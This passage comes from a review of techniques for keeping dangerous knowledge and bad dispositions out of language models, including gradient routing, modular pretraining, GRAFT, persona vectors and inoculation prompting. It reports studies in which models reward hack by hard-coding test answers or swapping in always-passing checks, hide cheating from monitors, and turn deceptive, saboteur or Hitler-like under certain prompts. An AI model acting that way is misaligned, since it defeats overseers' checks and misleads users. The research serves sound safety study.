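Ignorance is also less desirable when the aim is to shape a model's dispositions, because a model that knew nothing about deception would struggle to recognise a scam or understand why lying to its users is wrong. Tice's good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly added safety reflections to pretraining text, which cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92%. A variant of the method cut it to 1.01%.

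It is also harder to identify the text that causes a disposition. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), content filters caught 76% to 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice, but none of the screening methods identified which of two sets of false statements would make a model more misaligned. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filtered data by how much misalignment it was predicted to cause. In one test with GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that removing misaligned outputs from the model-generated text used in distillation also made almost no difference.

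The case for opposite treatment is still tentative. Tice's filtered model chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered one, so removing bad examples isn't always counterproductive. Li's result concerns toxicity in small models, and deception may work differently. However, Tice's team saw a hint of the pattern Li found. After fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the model that had read extra stories about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

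Some text combines the two targets. For example, a paper on how developers monitor an AI's reasoning could help a deceptive model avoid detection. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out such material while adding examples of good behaviour, and Chen and colleagues propose removing research that describes effective strategies for deception or sabotage. A model without that knowledge might be just as inclined to deceive but worse at it.

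## Training a model with removable modules

A developer who filters the training data needs a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects, and each model still learns whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to solve both problems. The developer sets aside part of the network before training and directs what the model learns from harmful text into that part. Deleting that part after training should leave a model much like one trained on filtered data, while keeping it gives a second version for trusted users. Pruning and unlearning depend on finding where a trained network stores knowledge, but with gradient routing the developer chooses the location in advance.

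### Blocking part of the gradient

Training computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation. A number v inside the network affects the loss through every later number u that depends directly on it, and backpropagation adds up these effects. Gradient routing multiplies each of them by a factor α that the developer chooses:

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v),

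where ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v rises slightly. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, the model can't learn anything through that connection. The factors can differ between documents or even between tokens, so a page about viruses can update different weights from a page about cooking. They affect only learning, and the network still uses all of its weights to predict the text.

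In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed what it learned from the word "California" into a single number in the residual stream. Increasing that number made the finished model write about California. The number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words.

They then tried the method on virology in a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as those for "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biothreat papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the damage to general performance. After the team retrained the model on two biothreat papers, its loss on other biothreat papers was still 0.18 above the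 original level, compared with 0.03 on web text. These increases correspond to rises in perplexity of about 20% and 3%.

Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement hardly changed the result, so the neurons had absorbed more about virology than just those tokens. But the remaining effect was modest, and the model hadn't learned to work without the removed neurons.

### Selective gradient masking

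*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which prepares the model for the deletion throughout training. Before training, the developer sets aside some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer. The weights that belong to them are the forget weights, and the rest are the retain weights. In the first experiment, the forget weights came from one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer.

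A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, which the model treats differently.

| Training text | While predicting (forward pass) | While learning (backward pass) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently harmful | All weights active | Gradients of retain weights set to zero | Forget weights only |
| Confidently harmless | Forget weights set to zero | No mask | Retain weights only |
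| Unlabelled | All weights active | No mask | All weights |

The mask on the forward pass makes the model predict harmless text without the forget weights, so removing them later hurts its performance less. After training, the developer permanently sets the forget weights to zero.

SGTM also blocks learning more precisely than the original method, which usually blocked the gradient at a neuron's activation. Blocking it there protects the weights that feed into the neuron, but lets harmful text change the weights that carry its activation to the next stage. It also distorts the gradient that reaches earlier layers. SGTM computes the whole gradient and then discards the updates to the retain weights.

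### Absorption

Harmful text that the classifier misses goes into the unlabelled group and can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues propose that the retain weights mostly don't learn the subject from this text, whereas a model trained on filtered data would learn it from text the filter missed. They call the effect absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the forget weights, and these features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject. This reduces the model's error and leaves less for the retain weights to learn.

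In a toy version, the model predicts a fact about a virus correctly once its score for the fact reaches 10. The score is the sum of contributions from the forget weights and the retain weights, both starting at zero. If four in five examples have labels, the forget weights learn from every example and the retain weights only from the unlabelled fifth. The forget weights' contribution therefore rises five times as fast, and learning stops when they contribute about 8.3 and the retain weights about 1.7. Deleting the forget weights leaves a score of 1.7. If the developer instead used a filter that missed the same fifth, the model would learn the fact entirely in weights that the developer keeps, and with enough examples its score would reach 10.

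The forget weights can learn from unlabelled harmful text only if they take part in predicting it. In an older modular design called DEMix, each document activates only the module for its own category, so unlabelled harmful text trains the general module. Cloud and colleagues compared DEMix with gradient routing on children's stories, using stories that mention forests or trees as the forget set. Deleting the DEMix module worked only when every forest story had a label. Gradient routing removed more than data filtering whenever some labels were missing, but it did more damage to performance on other stories.

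Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They turned off all the masks, gave the model new stories and measured

relative gradient norm = |∇θ| / |θ|,

which is the size of the gradient for a group of weights divided by the size of the weights themselves. Spanish stories mainly changed the forget weights, and English stories mainly changed the retain weights. The forget weights also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. With the masks off, nothing forced the updates into those weights, so this is good evidence that absorption occurs.

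The size of the updates doesn't fully explain the method's success. English updates to the retain weights were only slightly larger than Spanish ones, yet in other experiments with missing labels, those weights held very little knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates also matters. They made these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the forget weights had already specialised as much as they could.

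### Measuring the leak

To find out how much the retain weights learn from missed text, Shilov and colleagues deliberately left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. The model had 64 million weights. After deleting the forget weights, they compared its loss on Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on all of the English and varying amounts of Spanish. It did as well as an ordinary model would after reading about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

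leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. At its measured recall, the Deep Ignorance blocklist would miss about 70,000 relevant documents. With a leakage of 0.007, the model would learn about as much from those documents as it normally would from 500. But models learn fastest from their first examples, so training on 0.7% of the tokens can give a model much more than 0.7% of the knowledge.

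The leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That trend is encouraging, since larger models may need fewer missed examples to learn something dangerous from filtered data. However, all these models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to distinguish from English than weapons research is from medicine.

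SGTM also made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model finished training with about the same English loss that a model trained with an equally accurate filter had reached 80% of the way through training.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article one topic, and the biology articles were the forget set. An article filed under medicine can still contain a lot of biology, so the labels had natural errors. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

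At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either of the two filtered models. Its final loss on the neighbouring subjects fell between theirs. It therefore kept some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter had removed, but learned less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did.

To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the team fine-tuned each model on a mixture of half biology and half other text until its loss on biology text matched that of a model trained on all the data. They also tested RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on the forget set.

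| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the training set, or about 137 million tokens, so the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up. This is strong evidence that deleting the forget weights removed most of the model's biology knowledge rather than just hiding it. The small advantage over weak filtering is less convincing, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse in general. When the team started from a less-trained version of the weakly filtered model, with the same general loss as the SGTM model, the two recovered at about the same rate late in fine-tuning.

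SGTM needs more computation to reach the same general performance. The paper reports the increase as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The increase would apply to the whole training run, even if the harmful text were a tiny part of the data.

### Several modules in one model

The next step was to give each restricted subject its own module. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did this with a method called GRAM, developed at the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic. They added four small modules to every feed-forward layer, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, stood in for specialised code. The output of a layer is

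h(out) = E₁(h(in)) + m₂E₂(h(in)) + … + m₅E₅(h(in)),

where E₁ is the shared core, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router chooses the experts, but here the developer sets the switches. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. This text always updates the module, but only a randomly chosen portion of it updates the core's shared weights. General text always updates the shared weights and sometimes also updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core works whether the modules are on or off.

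Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified description in which the shared weights are frozen whenever the model trains on a restricted subject. In the main experiment, they were frozen only half of the time. Updating the shared weights more often improves the model's knowledge of the subject when the module is on, but it also leaves more of that knowledge in the model when the module is off.

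The main model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion general tokens, plus about 40 million on each restricted subject. Roland and colleagues measured performance by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. This ratio is roughly the inverse of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford used to measure the effect of filtering.

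GRAM nearly matched data filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions in the comparison, while GRAM needed one. Fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens of a removed subject restored about as little of that subject in GRAM as in the filtered models, but it undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. This attack was mild compared with the fine-tuning in Deep Ignorance, which used up to 300 million tokens.

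A model that matches a filtered one can still have some ability on the removed topic. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, the compute ratio for one removed topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, meaning that both models predicted these stories as well as an ordinary model did more than 60% of the way through training. This is presumably because much of what makes a story predictable is unrelated to its topic.

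A simpler method worked about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the restricted subjects, froze it and then trained a separate low-rank adapter for each subject. These adapters were larger than the rank-1 adapters used to study emergent misalignment. A developer with accurate labels might therefore not need gradient routing.

GRAM did better than adapters when several subjects were turned on at once. Its performance on virology was the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module, while combining the adapters made the model worse at every subject. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, the average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. They attribute this to absorption but haven't tested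 that explanation directly.

A random half of the labels was missing, but a real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as one that describes a laboratory method in everyday words. A module trained on scientific papers may be less useful for predicting such a document, so the module may absorb less of what the model learns from it. Roland and colleagues list non-random labeling errors as an open question.

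### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell, while general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Fine-tuning on a fixed amount of text also restored less of the removed knowledge in larger models. The team's explanation is that small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, which help with any subject, while larger models improve more by learning about the subject itself, which they can't do from general text.

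The results for the largest models are less certain because Roland and colleagues trained each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on. They attribute this anomaly to their training settings and marked their guess at the correct value with a dotted line. The anomaly favoured GRAM, but it suggests that settings chosen for small models can have unexpected effects in large ones.

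A more important caveat is that the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. As Roland and colleagues point out, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on what it can do, not on how far it lags behind another model. The compute ratio could therefore keep falling as models grow, even while the models with their modules deleted become more dangerous.

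### From research to released models

Anthropic said in July 2026 that it hadn't applied GRAM to any of its production models and wasn't sure it ever would. Later that month, Dario Amodei cited the work in a post about open-weights models, according to an AE Studio press release (2026). He described modular training as one of several possible ways to make such models safer. AE Studio didn't report any use of the method in a released model.

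Developers could use GRAM for open models by deleting the dangerous modules before publishing the weights. But the experiments show only that deleting a module leaves the model with about as much dangerous knowledge as filtering does, and an attacker could fine-tune the model on far more than 500,000 tokens.

Companies can't get the same result by adding modules to models they already have. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model and moves hazardous knowledge into them. With SGTM's masking rule alone, the model still scored 68.4% on the WMDP benchmark after the new experts were removed, because the original experts had learned the material before the masking began. The full method adds two mechanisms for moving existing knowledge out of the original experts, and using both removes more of the hazardous knowledge than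 using either alone. But as with other unlearning methods, it is unclear whether the original experts have really lost the knowledge.

### Objections to modular training

All of these models are small by current standards. Roland and colleagues say the trends are favourable up to 5 billion weights, but they haven't checked whether they continue beyond that size. They also don't know what happens when a developer uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the model into an assistant. The shared weights might learn some of the restricted material if the modules stay on during that stage, but with the modules off, the assistant might not learn to use them well when a trusted user needs them.

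Neither SGTM nor GRAM has been shown to remove a dangerous ability, because both teams measured only loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text. Loss usually predicts performance on practical tasks, as Roland and colleagues argue, but it is an average. A model could have a high loss on biology because it fails badly on a few words, while still predicting the rest well. Shilov and colleagues checked SGTM for this and found somewhat higher losses across biology text. With GRAM, the increase was concentrated on specialised words, which probably matter most. Both results are reassuring, but neither shows whether the model could still give someone a working laboratory procedure.

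Another objection is that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge or read it in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering, which failed when the Deep Ignorance team gave its models the relevant abstracts. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, someone asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could rediscover whatever they lacked. The reply was that a company can monitor what users put into a prompt, and that misusing a model is more expensive if it first has to read millions of tokens of virology. The point about monitoring doesn't apply to open models.

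The developer also has to name the dangerous subjects before training. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* proposes 16 categories, including cybersecurity, manipulation, the methods developers use to test the model, and the model's knowledge that it is an AI. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM could still separate 20 story topics, although the model kept slightly more of the removed topics than it did when there were only four.

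Absorption may help with material that resembles a named category, as "Oregon" resembled "California", but there is little reason to expect it to help with a danger that nobody anticipated. A company that discovered a new dangerous subject after training would have to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the subject.

Even after naming a category, the developer has to decide whether the biology that vaccine research needs goes into the module or the core. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

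One reader of the essay also argued that leading companies would prefer filtering because gradient routing reduces general performance somewhat, and that gradient routing's main advantage is that it works with incomplete labels. Another reader expected harmful knowledge to leak into earlier layers, since the gradient passes through the forget weights on its way back. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by blocking every update to the retain weights, but for unlabelled text it relies on absorption to keep the leak small.

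### Routing a goal in a small grid

A disposition might also have its own module if training could separate good behaviour from bad as it occurred. Cloud and colleagues tried this with an agent on a five-by-five grid, where one square contained a diamond and another a ghost. The agent was supposed to go to the diamond. The training program could tell in only some episodes which of the two the agent had reached. The agent could also see whether a square was supervised, so it could learn to behave well only under supervision.

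The agent's network had one module for diamonds, one for ghosts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent was known to have reached the ghost, the episode trained only the ghost module and trained the gate to favour it. Episodes in which the agent was known to have reached a diamond did the same for the diamond module. All other episodes trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond module.

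Gradient routing worked to some extent even with 1% supervision. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much supervision. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid supervised ghosts but went to unsupervised ones when they were nearby.

The experiment used a network with about 273,000 weights in a very simple world, and ordinary training may have been a weak baseline. An informal replication later found that ordinary training nearly matched gradient routing if the researchers stopped training before the agent learned to exploit the gaps in supervision.

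### Routing reward hacking

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The usual response is to penalise cheating that a monitor catches, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper's method, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide which weights each attempt updates and leaves the reward unchanged, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating.

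GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two adapters, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When the monitor flags an attempt as cheating, GRAFT updates only the forget adapter, at twice the usual strength. Otherwise it updates both adapters, even if the attempt contains cheating that the monitor missed. GRAFT also trains the model on separate tasks with only the retain adapter on, preferably tasks where the model can't cheat. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

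The main test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a solution and the code for checking it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or switching to an easier problem. The monitor caught only the always-passing checks.

Penalising what the monitor caught eliminated those checks, but the model then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With GRAFT, up to 38% of attempts used an always-passing check before the team deleted the forget adapter, and almost none cheated in any way afterwards. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the team updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the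 model still cheated about 22% of the time.

This seems to separate a bad disposition from a useful skill, but absorption may not be why it worked. While the forget adapter was on, the model could already get full reward with always-passing checks, so training put little pressure on it to find other ways to cheat. The retain adapter was therefore trained on few undetected cheats.

The team's smaller experiments are better evidence that GRAFT can deal with cheating that the model attempts. In one, a model with 135 million weights answered simple questions and got extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". When trained with a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently, while GRAFT suppressed both words. In some of these experiments, undetected cheating continued throughout training but mostly disappeared when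 the forget adapter was removed.

Ward and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is absorption, and the other is that the forget adapter already makes the undetected cheating likely, so the model has less to learn from each example. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training, works on the same principle. Ward and colleagues looked for the difference in gradient norms that Shilov and colleagues had found but didn't see a strong one.

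They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the finished model never did. Given the same instruction, the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods, including GRAFT without routing, cheated on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, so the benefit in ordinary use is unclear. The team also trained only one model with each method.

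GRAFT removed too much in this case, judged against a model that was never trained on the cheating. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an instruction to cheat isn't necessarily desirable, because the model isn't following its user's instructions. A security tester, for example, might want to know how someone could cheat on a test.

GRAFT can also fail if the model learns to cheat on every attempt, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from. Unflagged honest attempts update both adapters, so deleting one can remove part of a useful skill. Without the practice tasks, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a shorter account of the project, that it used only small models and simple monitors.

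Routing a disposition like deception would be harder because the monitor has to recognise at least some examples. What the forget adapter learns from these must then generalise to the kinds of deception that the monitor misses. The forget adapter from the puzzle experiment sometimes made the model cheat in other environments, which is a little evidence that this can happen.

A separate informal experiment used pairs of honest and cheating solutions, instead of a monitor, to give two adapters different starting weights, then trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model normally. Deleting the adapter that had started closer to cheating reduced the cheating rate from about 53% to 20%, but the remaining model solved only about 17% of the problems honestly.

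## Keeping bad traits out of the weights during fine-tuning

GRAFT trains cheating into an adapter that the developer later deletes. Two simpler methods replace the adapter, one with a direction added to the activations and the other with an instruction added to the prompt. The addition carries the bad trait while the model trains on imperfect data, and the developer removes it before deployment. Both methods target dispositions and suit data in which the same examples teach a useful skill and a bad habit, because filtering out those examples would lose the skill too.

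### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They worked with evil, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes) and hallucination (inventing facts). The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language, which an automated process turns into pairs of opposite instructions. One such pair, printed in *Steering at the Source* (2026), tells the model either to show malice and cause suffering or to be ethical and helpful. The model answers questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is

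v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it).

Steering then replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers use the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

Soligo's team also found a misaligned direction by subtracting one average from another, but they needed a misaligned model to do it. A persona vector comes from the original model, so a developer can compute it before any fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these vectors change most early in pretraining and continue to be refined afterward, which fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already has.

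### Adding the trait during training

If fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, its developer can subtract the sycophancy vector whenever the model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

A toy example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's sycophancy level starts at 0, but the model fits its training examples best when its activations have a level of 3. If the loss is (s − 3)², where s is the level, the gradient is 2(s − 3), which starts at −6, and training changes the weights until they produce a level of 3. If the developer instead adds a vector that raises the level by 3 throughout training, the gradient is zero from the start, so the weights don't learn sycophancy but can still learn everything else in the examples. When the developer stops adding the vector, the level returns to 0. Adding only 2 would make the weights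 learn the remaining 1, and adding 4 would make them learn −1, leaving the model less sycophantic than it was originally.

Chen and Arditi compared the two methods in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more, presumably because a model that has seen neither can't tell a new fact from an invented one. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards, strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level, cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount, with accuracy at 79%. It also preserved the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, while subtraction lowered it substantially.

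The difference makes sense if the fine-tuned weights use the hallucination direction to recall the new facts. Subtracting that direction then removes something the model needs for recall, as in case (c) of the two-unit example. With preventative steering, the model has to learn the facts in a way that mostly works without the vector.

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on ordinary medical data that didn't encourage any of the three traits. Sycophancy and hallucination, which were already low, fell to about zero, as the toy example predicts when a developer adds more of a trait than the data encouraged. MMLU scores barely changed.

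A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), found the method much less effective. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores that remained with the strongest steering. The last column shows how often harmful requests succeeded on one standard test, without and with steering, in the models trained on hallucination data.

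| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering at one layer may be part of the reason, since Chen and Arditi steered at every layer. The training data also induced the traits much more strongly than a list of new facts does.

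Surprisingly, steering against hallucination improved the models' refusals (last column) far more than it changed hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened those refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage. But in the Llama model, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores changed by about 2 points or less in every case, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed both changes. Each figure comes from a single training run.

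### Asking for the bad behaviour

In the second method, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Anthropic describes preventative steering as a variant that doesn't change the prompts. Two teams developed inoculation prompting independently and adopted the same name after learning of each other's work.

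Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on solutions to programming problems that cheat. Each problem came with one test, and the solution passed it by hard-coding the expected answer. For example, a function that should find the largest number in a list might always return 9 because that is the correct answer in the test. Training on such solutions teaches a model to cheat, so the team added an instruction to each problem asking for this kind of cheating. One version of the instruction was to write code that would pass the given test but fail on any other input.

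Without the instruction, the finished model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained normally. For two of the four instructions tested, it also solved more than it had before training, even though every solution in its training data was a cheat. Those solutions still contained correct Python and followed the requested format, so the model could learn something useful from them.

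*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gave a simpler demonstration. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After training, without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. It had learned the capitals but mostly not the Spanish, even though every training example contained both. The separation wasn't perfect, since the model also used capitals less than it would have if trained without the instruction.

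Tan and colleagues then tried the method against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or a new dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. The last result is surprising because liking out-of-tune recorder solos isn't malicious. They suggest that the model still detects some bad intent in such answers, which the instruction explains.

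### Why the instruction helps

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour more likely before any training, so training changes the weights less. For a one-token answer, training raises the answer's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model would start its answer in Spanish only 1% of the time, the strength is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 95%, the strength is only 0.05.

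Several results support this. An instruction of similar length and style that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no effect on emergent misalignment. Tan's team also trained a model to expect that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then reduced how much the model learned to speak Spanish, although a similar experiment with capital letters and an assistant called Alice worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases.

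The fifth case doesn't fit as well. None of the instructions made the 7-billion-weight Qwen model cheat before training, yet they reduced cheating afterwards. The instructions may have made cheating more likely, but not common enough to show up in the tests. Or the model may have learned to cheat only when the instruction is present, in which case the trait is still in the weights and the instruction triggers it.

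### Misalignment from reward hacking

Most of these experiments briefly fine-tuned models on prepared answers. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that came closer to how developers train real models. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Learning to cheat this way could also lead the model to deceive and sabotage. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the problem worse, perhaps because a model rewarded for cheating despite the ban also learns to disobey.

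*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of MacDiarmid's team's attempts to fix the misalignment. Ordinary safety training removed it in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues said that Anthropic had begun using the method to train Claude.

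Between a tenth and a quarter of the misalignment therefore remained. MacDiarmid's team thinks the instruction works by breaking a link the model learned in pretraining between cheating and being a bad character. If so, the method limits how far the harm spreads, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce cheating. The tests also left out the training instruction, so they couldn't show whether the model would behave worse if a prompt contained something similar.

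### Prompts that bring the trait back

Dubiński and colleagues tested this and found that inoculated models often become misaligned again under certain prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The trained model behaved well with no system prompt, but some harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought back misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. The same prompts didn't do this to the original model or to one trained on secure code.

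A more extreme experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, into 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for that format, a model trained on the mixture claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But including the instruction in a prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also trigger the persona, despite meaning the opposite. With a different training instruction, only very similar prompts brought the persona back, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

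This is good evidence that the models had learned to make the trait depend on the instruction. If inoculation had only kept the trait out of the weights, restoring the instruction shouldn't have made the model claim to be Hitler three times as often as a model trained without inoculation.

The same work qualifies a result from Betley's original study, where training on insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment if users had requested the code for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained that way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question also mentioned preparing a class, though GPT-4o showed no clear effect. Diluting the bad examples has a similar weakness. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when asked to format its answer as a Python string.

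The instruction triggers less misalignment later if the model trains on answers it would have given anyway. When the instruction returned, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6% of the time after training on another model's deliberately wrong trivia answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own wrong answers. Only the exact instruction triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. Training on written-out reasoning as well as answers reduced misalignment further in a DeepSeek model. In tests with two models, the instruction triggered more misalignment when the training answers were more improbable. In MacDiarmid's study, the instruction was present both when the model produced its attempts and when it learned from them, and the model reasoned in writing throughout. Dubiński and colleagues think this partly explains why inoculation worked better there, but they didn't test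 reinforcement learning.

They also left out preventative steering, which may have a similar weakness because a prompt that moves the activations in the direction of the vector would recreate the conditions of training.

### Narrowing the trigger

A developer can at least look for prompts that are likely to bring the trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring it back most strongly produce activations closer to those produced by the training instruction. A developer can also train the model so that the instruction no longer triggers the trait. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), the inoculated model answers questions without the instruction, then learns to give the same answers with it. This works on an instruction the developer wrote, but unrelated prompts that also bring the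 trait back are harder to list.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. If every example carries the instruction, the model gets no examples of how to behave without it. They took the 5% of examples known to be free of the bad trait, gave them a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. The other examples kept the instruction. In six tests on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the bad trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait.

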